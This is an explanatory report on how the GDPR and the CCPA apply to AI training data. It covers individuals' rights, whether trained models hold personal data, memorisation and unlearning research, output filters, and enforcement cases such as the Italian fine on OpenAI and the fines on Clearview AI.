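Article 11 can leave people with less control over data that a developer has tried to protect. In one of the CNIL's examples, an organisation that blurs the faces in an image dataset doesn't have to keep the originals to help people find their own pictures. This is reasonable if the blurring works, but if it doesn't, friends may still recognise someone whom the developer says it can't find.

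### Access, correction, erasure and objection

Under Article 15, Lena can get a copy of her 14 posts and any labels or other data attached to them, in a form she can understand. The developer may have to remove other members' replies to protect those members' rights. It must also tell her who has received the data and give her any available information about where it came from. If the developer hasn't recorded the source of each post, the CNIL expects it to describe all the sources it used.

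The copy shows that the developer's software labelled her "professional cyclist". She can have this corrected under Article 16.

Because the developer relies on legitimate interests, Lena can object under Article 21. She explains that a former partner has been following her and that the posts describe her Sunday route. The developer would struggle to show compelling grounds for keeping 14 posts among millions. If her objection succeeds, Article 17 entitles her to erasure. She would have another ground for erasure if a post revealed an illness and no Article 9 exception covered it. If the developer had relied on consent, she could have withdrawn it instead.

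An objection is most useful before training, when the developer only has to leave some posts out. The CNIL encourages tools like the opt-out lists that the EDPB suggests for scrapers, and compares them to the opt-outs that copyright holders already use. Even a late objection should apply to future collection. Otherwise, a developer that deletes Lena's posts will collect them again the next time it scrapes the forum.

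### Telling the two universities

Article 19 requires the developer to tell each recipient about any correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The developer must also name the recipients if Lena asks. It can easily write to two universities. If it had published the dataset, Article 17 would require it to take reasonable steps to inform others who were using her posts. But if it had never recorded who downloaded the files, it might be able to do little more than post a notice.

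The CNIL therefore recommends logging downloads or, where possible, distributing data through an interface that can pass on changes. It also considers it good practice to announce new versions and to use the licence to require reusers to apply corrections and deletions. These measures have to be in place before the first download, since the developer can't add a term to a licence that people have already accepted.

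### A request in California

Suppose Theo Park, who lives in Sacramento, uses the same chatbot. The company is a business under the CCPA. It holds his chats, a job history bought from a data broker, and some posts from his public blog.

Theo can ask the company to tell him what personal information it has collected about him, to correct it and to delete it. The company has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it notifies him. His right to know covers the previous 12 months, and he can ask for older information collected since 1 January 2022 unless providing it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. None of these rights covers the blog posts if they count as "publicly available".

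Under section 7022 of the CCPA regulations, the company may refuse to delete Theo's information if it can't verify his identity, but it must tell him why. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 7022* reproduces an earlier version of that section, which lets a business comply by erasing information, deidentifying it or combining it into aggregate data. The company could therefore keep parts of the chats if nobody could reasonably link them to Theo. The company must also pass the request on to its service providers.

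If the job history from the broker is wrong, correcting only the company's copy might not help for long, because the broker could send the same mistake again. Since 2026, a business has had to tell the consumer where the inaccurate information came from, or tell the source to correct it, according to a summary of the new rules by the CPPA (CalPrivacy).

Until SB 923 takes effect on 1 January 2027, Theo's right to delete covers only information that the company collected from him, so the company can delete his chats and keep the broker's file. The new law lets a business keep a record of the request and the minimum data it needs to make sure that third-party information stays deleted (CalMatters, 2026).

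The exceptions still let a business keep information that it reasonably needs for security, for fixing errors, or for internal uses that match the consumer's expectations and the context in which they provided it. A chatbot company could try to use the last exception to keep Theo's chats for training, especially if it explained the training prominently at sign-up. That argument hardly works for the broker's file, because Theo never provided it to the company.

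### Hamburg's view that a model stores no personal data

The company can delete Theo's chats, and the developer in Vienna can delete Lena's posts, but both have already used the data to train models. A model consists largely of numerical parameters that training adjusts. Regulators disagree about whether those numbers can be personal data.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argues in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a large language model stores no personal data. Its reasoning starts with tokens, the short fragments that software divides text into. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how likely each fragment is to follow others. The CJEU has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data when someone could link them to a person, but those numbers are meant to identify a particular device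 or car, while a fragment such as "ller" is not. On this view, training turns people's details into general patterns.

The authority accepts that researchers have extracted training data from some models, but it considers the effort disproportionate for an ordinary user and thinks bypassing a developer's protections might be illegal. It also notes that a model can produce a correct detail by coincidence, so a match doesn't always prove that the model memorised the detail.

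If this is right, Lena has no rights over the model itself. She can still demand access, correction or erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company could also lawfully use a model that another developer had trained unlawfully, although that developer would remain responsible for the training.

The argument from tokens seems too strong. A single letter in a text file doesn't identify anyone either, yet the file may contain a medical record. The question is whether someone can recover information about a person from the whole. The argument from effort is better, but it depends on the facts and weakens as extraction gets easier. The paper cites a 2023 project that spent only $200 on queries, though it argues that this figure leaves out the researchers' time, their expertise and the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison.

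### The EDPB's case-by-case test

Five months later, in Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. It distinguished models by what their developers designed them to do. A model designed to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, or to answer questions with personal data from its training set, can't be anonymous.

For other models, regulators must decide case by case. The board accepts that information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though it no longer looks like the original text. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk both of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model and of a user obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get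 the data.

A model that only a few employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download. Regulators should look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether it used privacy-preserving training, and how well the model resisted attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. A developer that can't document effective measures may also have breached its duty of accountability.

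This fits the GDPR's definition of personal data better than Hamburg's general rule, but it makes the outcome less predictable. Other authorities have since taken similar positions. Germany's federal commissioner stated in a consultation opened in July 2025 that models can reproduce personal information verbatim (BfDI (2025)). The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures.

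### AB 1008 and the arguments about it

Under California's AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the CCPA, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

Before the bill passed, the state privacy agency's staff recommended supporting it. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) argued that the bill only restated existing law and would help people use their rights to access, correct and delete information in AI systems. She cited researchers at Indiana University who had got ChatGPT to output the email addresses of *New York Times* reporters.

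In *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other business groups asked the governor to veto the bill. They wrote that "model weights are just numbers" and contain no personal information, citing the Hamburg paper. They also objected that nobody had disputed that the CCPA applies to information in any format, and that the bill didn't define "AI systems". They thought a separate bill on training-data transparency (AB 2013) dealt more directly with concerns about training.

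The complaint about the missing definition is fair, because a "system" can include a model, its filters and a connection to a search engine, and so might output someone's address that the model never learned. Francis and colleagues note that the legislature removed an express reference to model weights from an earlier draft. A legislative analysis of the bill suggested that a business could satisfy a deletion request by filtering outputs, leaving the person's data out of training, fine-tuning the model or changing its parameters directly. The legislature therefore seems to have cared mostly about what a system outputs.

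The objection that weights are only numbers is less persuasive, because an encrypted file also looks like meaningless data until someone decodes it. Still, a chatbot that repeats an address its user has just typed is literally "capable of outputting personal information", and it would be odd if that alone meant its model stored personal information. CalPrivacy or the courts will have to decide how much of a system a deletion request covers. Their decision could also affect sales, since Francis and colleagues point out that buying a model that contains personal information might bring the same duties as buying a database.

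### How much models memorise

A model memorises training examples when it retains them in a form that can reappear in its output. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same figure held for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store at most 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 0.006% of a 60-terabyte training text.

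This supports Hamburg's point that nobody could reconstruct the whole training set from the model. It is less reassuring for an individual, because a ten-digit phone number takes up only about 33 bits. The model would have room for more than 800 million such numbers, although training is not designed to fill its capacity that way.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, language models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists duplicates as a warning sign and recommends removing near-copies as well as exact ones. It adds that models tend to memorise rare or unusual records early. If Lena's posts appear only once, the model is much less likely to repeat them than a biography copied across hundreds of sites, but it may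 still retain an unusual detail.

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google tested open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on passages sampled from their training data. The models reproduced long passages much less often than Google's earlier models did, and Google's detection software found no personal information in the text the models had memorised. However, the test covered only a sample, and such software detects phone numbers more reliably than it detects personal details in ordinary prose, such as a description of someone's Sunday bike ride.

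Commercial models can still retain long passages that appear in many places. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported recovering 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. We can infer little about forum posts from these figures, because so many copies of the novel exist online. But they show that a widely used chatbot can hold far more text than its ordinary answers suggest.

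Removing one person's details can also affect other people. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar and colleagues, 2025) found that adding personal details to the training data could increase the memorisation of other people's details by up to 7.5 times, and that removing some details could lead the model to memorise others it hadn't previously reproduced. So if the developer retrains its model without Lena's posts, it should test the new model for other people's data as well as hers.

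Developers can limit memorisation during training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the model. Google used it for VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, and detected no memorisation in its tests. However, the method reduced the model's quality to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

### Retraining without the data

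The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. The developer deletes Lena's posts from the dataset, trains a new model and replaces the old one. The new model can't have learned anything from those posts, though it may have learned the same facts from another page. The developer can check by repeating its memorisation tests. The developer also has to get users to stop using the old version, which is difficult if they have downloaded it.

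Few developers could afford to retrain a large model for each request. The CNIL lets them batch requests for the next scheduled retraining and use filters until then. It also weighs the cost of retraining against the harm to the person. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that accurately describes public figures' roles, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a claimant received, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

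### Unlearning and its tests

Ideally, machine unlearning would make an existing model match one retrained without the data. Researchers therefore check whether the model still reproduces the text or can answer questions about it, whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training set, and how well the model still performs other tasks.

Many methods pass some of these tests and fail others. *MUSE* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) evaluated eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most reduced word-for-word copying and knowledge of the removed material to some extent, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. Information can also return after a method appears to have worked. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge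 they were supposed to lose, but 83% after the researchers compressed them, as companies often do to make models cheaper to run.

A developer that uses unlearning should therefore test the version of the model that people will use. CNIL's *PANAME* describes a project by French public bodies to build a shared software library for checking how well models protect privacy, which may make this testing easier.

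If a chatbot looks up answers in a separate database, the operator can delete Lena's entry there without unlearning. The CNIL warns that people may blame the model for information that came from such a database or a web search, and so send their request to the wrong company.

### What a filter leaves in place

An output filter checks a chatbot's answer and blocks or changes parts of it before the user sees it, but it removes nothing from the model. To test the filter, the developer needs to ask for Lena Hofer's information in many different ways and check that the filter doesn't also hide answers about other people with the same name.

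The CNIL accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate, if the developer shows that they work and that users can't bypass them. It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a list of people who have objected. Such a list is sensitive, and a chatbot's unusual silence about a person could reveal that they are on it. Francis and colleagues point out that a developer may also have to keep someone's information to block it.

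Filters are a poor solution for open models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Privacy World's criticism that filters only hide data is partly right. A good filter prevents much of the practical harm if nobody outside the company can access the data, but it doesn't amount to erasure.

### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had invented a date of birth for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. *Generative AI and data protection* reports that OpenAI neither corrected the information nor answered his request to know what information it was processing. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the date only by blocking all information about him.

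A filter on Schrems's name would keep the false birth date out of the chatbot's answers, but it would also block accurate information about him. He had a right to correction, and blocking all answers about him doesn't correct the date. A filter that hides only birth dates would block less, but it still wouldn't supply the right date.

Erasing data might not help either. If ChatGPT guessed Schrems's date, there may be no false record in the training data to delete, and a model trained on less information about him might guess more often. Connecting the chatbot to a reliable source could correct its answer without changing the model. That would be enough under the Hamburg authority's approach, which applies the right to correction to a chatbot's output. Under the EDPB's approach, the developer would also have to consider what the model itself contains.

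In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also included true details, such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the claim, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, which the man had no way to check.

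## What regulators and courts do when the rules are broken

A complaint like noyb's about an incorrect date of birth can lead to much more than a correction. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a company to comply with the law or erase personal data, restrict or ban its use of the data, and fine it. California's regulators can also impose fines and order changes, but individuals there can sue in far fewer situations than under the GDPR.

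### Fines and damages under the GDPR

A company that trains without a legal basis, breaks the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR or ignores people's rights risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €3 billion could be fined up to €120 million. For failures such as skipping an impact assessment or not reporting a data breach, the limit is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher.

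In 2023 the CJEU held that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. In March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court agreed with the country's regulator that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but annulled the regulator's largest fine, €746 million, because the regulator hadn't assessed negligence, according to PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

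Even a valid fine can take years to collect. In Ireland, where many of the largest technology companies have their EU headquarters, a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, or less than 0.5%.

People can also claim compensation under Article 82, for distress as well as financial loss. The CJEU requires them to prove that the breach harmed them, but the harm needn't be serious. In November 2024, in a case about profiles that strangers had scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can itself be damage. It suggested about €100 for someone who had suffered no other harm. That is probably too little for one person to sue over, but the total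 could be large if thousands of people join a collective action.

### What a leak could cost in California

CalPrivacy or the attorney general can seek up to $2,663 for each violation of the CCPA. The maximum is $7,988 if the violation was intentional or involved someone the business knew was under 16. These amounts have applied since January 2025, and CalPrivacy must adjust them for inflation again in January 2027. The statute has no rule for counting violations. If a company ignored opt-out requests from 10,000 people and each request counted once, the maximum at the lower rate would be $26.63 million.

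Under the CCPA, individuals can sue only over a data breach that meets the conditions in section 1798.150 of the Civil Code. Someone must have accessed and stolen or disclosed the information without authorisation, the business must have neither encrypted nor redacted it, and the business's poor security must have caused the breach. The section covers only some kinds of information, such as a name together with a social security number, medical details or a faceprint, or an email address with its password. A leaked file of forum posts under usernames usually wouldn't qualify, even if the posts were embarrassing. People also can't use this section to sue a business for training a model on their chats without the required consent.

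Suppose thieves exploit a company's poor security to copy an unencrypted training set containing the names and Social Security numbers of 50,000 Californians. A court can award each person between $107 and $799 per incident, or their actual losses if those are higher. Statutory damages for one incident would therefore total between $5.35 million (50,000 × $107) and $39.95 million (50,000 × $799). If only 20,000 of the records pair a name with a Social Security number, the minimum falls to $2.14 million.

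Before claiming these fixed sums, people must give the business 30 days to cure the violation. Improving its security after the theft doesn't count as a cure.

### A model trained on unlawfully processed data

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepts that an authority can, besides imposing a fine, order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if this would be proportionate. It can consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, the cost of a remedy and whether the developer could correct the problem by retraining.

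Suppose a developer in Lisbon trains a customer-service model on people's emails without a legal basis, then runs the model while it still contains personal data. If the data protection authority ordered the developer to delete that data, the developer could no longer use it in the model either. Without such an order, the authority must decide from the facts whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, it must count the earlier breach against itself in the balancing test.

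If a bank in Porto runs the model instead, the bank is responsible for ensuring that its own use is lawful. The authority would ask whether the bank made an appropriate check before deploying it. The developer's breach wouldn't automatically make the bank's use unlawful, but it would weigh against the bank if the bank relied on legitimate interests.

The result is different if the developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it. If operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect it. When the bank's customers type their own details into the model, the GDPR applies to those details, but the earlier breach doesn't make processing them unlawful.

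This may let a developer keep the benefit of unlawful training, but the authority can still fine the developer for that training and order it to remedy the breach. The developer must also show that the model is anonymous, which is hard for a large language model but more realistic for a small classifier that has learned only a few general patterns.

### What a company that buys a model must check

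The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check where the training data came from, whether any of it came from a personal data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the GDPR. If such a finding has been published, the company could hardly claim that it didn't know.

How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risks to the people in the training data. The Porto bank should look harder at a public chatbot that might reveal someone's emails than at an internal tool that sorts invoices. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB says authorities may consider this declaration but should not treat it as conclusive.

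The bank should ask for the developer's legal basis, a description of the sources and the results of any memorisation tests. Its contract should require the developer to pass on deletions and any later findings by regulators. A small supplier may agree to all this, but a bank that rents access to one of the largest models may get only the developer's published summary. The EDPB doesn't specify whether that would be enough.

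National law can be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see details from other people's accounts. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It suspended the ban in April after OpenAI offered to cooperate, but continued its investigation.

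In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first fine on generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not:

- reported the March 2023 breach to it;
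- shown that it had identified a legal basis before it began training;
- given people adequate information;
- set up a system to check users' ages;
- run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

On training, the Garante faulted OpenAI for failing to prove that it had chosen a legal basis in time, which is a breach of accountability. That finding left open whether a legal basis could cover the training.

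OpenAI challenged the fine in the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which suspended it in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The case depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its sanctions procedure and nine months before the fine.

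The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date, and said it had sent its evidence on continuing breaches to Ireland. The Tribunale di Roma disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if nobody has yet made a final decision. The court found that the Garante had been entitled to open the case but should have handed it over in February 2024.

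The law firm Advant Nctm notes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, and it expects the Irish authority to take up the substance of the case. By early December, the Irish authority did not appear to have announced a decision, and there appeared to be no reports of a further appeal by the Garante.

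PPC Land argues that the one-stop shop gives companies an incentive to settle in a particular country, and that the timing of such a move can decide whether a fine survives. This is a weakness, since opening a subsidiary changed which authority could judge OpenAI's earlier conduct. But without the rule, a company operating in 27 countries would face 27 investigations of the same training run, perhaps with conflicting results. The rule would be easier to defend if the lead authority had to decide transferred cases by a fixed date.

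Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up Europe's record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count leaves out the Garante's €5 million fine in April 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The Garante faulted Luka's legal basis, its privacy notice and its lack of age checks, but left the model's training to a separate inquiry, so this fine doesn't settle when training is lawful either.

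### X's posts and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has affected AI training more through agreements than through fines. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court over X's use of European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend the practice. On 4 September the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that the case had ended because X had agreed to make the suspension permanent.

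The undertaking covered data that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The Journal reported that X had to delete this data. The DPC obtained the undertaking within a month, far faster than any fine, but the High Court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The DPC also did not announce any order to delete or retrain a Grok model.

In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok and had told people enough about it. *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the inquiry as ongoing, and no decision seems to have followed by early December 2026. The Cologne ruling on Meta came from urgent proceedings, so a decision on X could be the first in Europe to apply the GDPR's tests in full to a large language model's training data.

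The DPC has also negotiated with Meta and LinkedIn. Both had to improve their notices, use less data and protect under-18s better before training on Europeans' data, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The DPC hasn't approved either company's training or found it compliant, so neither can cite the talks as proof that its training is lawful.

AI agents that can read a user's email and messages to act on them caused a new dispute in November 2026. X confirmed that, at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), it had stopped training on information its agent, Grok Bot, gathered about people other than its users (POLITICO, relayed in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*). On 4 December, the DPC announced that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train on private messages obtained through such tools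 (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

The DPC stated that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". Few regulators have been so categorical about any kind of training data. But the statement isn't a formal decision, and the DPC didn't explain which provisions such training would break or whether consent from everyone in a conversation could make it compliant. The statement focuses on email and direct messages, so it is arguable whether it applies to what people type to a chatbot.

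### The fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, has scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of them to police forces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and there is no sign that Clearview has paid any of it.

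Clearview has no office in the EU, and the authorities have found no assets there to seize. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in commercial disputes, but they generally won't collect another country's fines. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* treats Clearview as a test of whether Europe can enforce the GDPR, and concludes that the test is going badly so far. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who might then face consequences if they travelled to Europe.

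Authorities can also act against Clearview's customers. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor for using the service unlawfully. Authorities can collect fines from customers inside the EU, which is one reason for a company to check a foreign model's training data before deploying the model.

The UK is still arguing over whether its law applies at all. Its Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the questions that the Court of Appeal heard from 19 to 21 October 2026:

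- Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK?
- If not, is its work closely enough related to monitoring by its clients?
- If so, does the work escape the UK GDPR because those clients are foreign states?

The campaign group Privacy International told the judges that only states, not private contractors, can claim the protection due to states. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. The Court of Appeal doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Its answer to the first question would matter to any foreign developer that scrapes British people's data and has no customers in the UK.

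### What California has punished

Most of California's recent cases concern people's right to stop businesses from selling their data. On 17 November, the California Privacy Protection Agency announced that Hertz had failed to process opt-out signals from people's browsers and had made opting out needlessly difficult (*Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). The $1.55 million fine equals about 580 violations at $2,663 each, so a settlement can be far below the theoretical maximum.

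On the same day, the agency fined the clothing retailer Filson $217,987. It also ordered Filson to stop passing data from people's devices to advertising companies until it can certify that it complies. FedEx had agreed to pay $2.975 million earlier in the month. In October, Lyft settled for $1.8 million over the lack of an opt-out in its app, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). General Motors received the largest recent penalty, $12.75 million, in May for sharing data from people's cars.

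CalPrivacy has also brought 17 actions against data brokers, mainly for failing to register. The fine is usually $200 per day of delay, so S&P Global paid $62,600 for 313 days. A large broker might regard that as a minor cost, but the agency can also add charges under the CCPA, as it did against LocateSmarter in August 2026.

None of the violations described in these announcements concerns AI training. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board decisions* lists only each company's name and the law involved, so a decision could mention training in passing, but no California case appears to depend on it.

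The closest precedent for an AI training case under the CCPA is probably the California attorney general's $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline in July 2025. He accused Healthline of breaking the law's purpose limits by giving advertisers the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular illness. The same limits apply to AI training, so a similar case could follow against a business that trains on its customers' information when they never expected that use.

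### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models, but it did so under laws on unfair and deceptive practices and children's privacy, not the CCPA. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. The company had told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but had switched it on by default for most of them. It had also used some of their photographs to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The settlement included no fine, but it required Everalbum to delete the faceprints of people who hadn't consented, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

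In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million because its weight-loss app for children had collected data from under-13s without their parents' permission. It also had to delete the data and any algorithms built with it. The FTC imposed similar terms on the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

These orders remove the commercial benefit of the breach, which a modest fine may not do. They dealt with fairly specialised systems. Deleting a general-purpose model because a small part of its data was unlawful would be much harder to justify as proportionate, and neither the FTC nor an EU authority appears to have ordered it. Unlearning might be a less drastic remedy than deletion if regulators come to trust it.

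X has petitioned the FTC to end a 2022 privacy order, issued when the company was called Twitter, arguing that the order blocks its AI work. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reported that the FTC opened the request for public comment on 3 June 2026. The order doesn't require X to delete a model, but the FTC's decision may show how far it still wants to use privacy orders to restrain AI developers.

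### Breaches that are easy to see

Regulators have mostly punished breaches they can observe from outside a company. An investigator can test an opt-out button in a few minutes and look up whether a broker has registered. But the investigator needs the company's records, and probably a technical expert, to find out whether a developer filtered health posts from a scrape or kept using a volunteer's recordings after she withdrew. A lack of fines for such failures is therefore weak evidence that developers comply.

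Several of the most important duties for training datasets still lack a decisive case. No final EU decision settles whether a large general scrape passes the balancing test, or how much sensitive data the law allows a developer's filters to miss. The EDPB's standard for companies that buy models hasn't led to a prominent penalty either. In California, nobody has yet tested whether training a chatbot on its users' conversations is compatible with the users' reasons for typing them.

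Data protection authorities can investigate training that happened years ago, and a developer that didn't record its legal basis, sources and filters at the time will find it hard to reconstruct them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began its case against OpenAI over a missing record of this kind, and the court in Rome left the question open for the Irish regulator.
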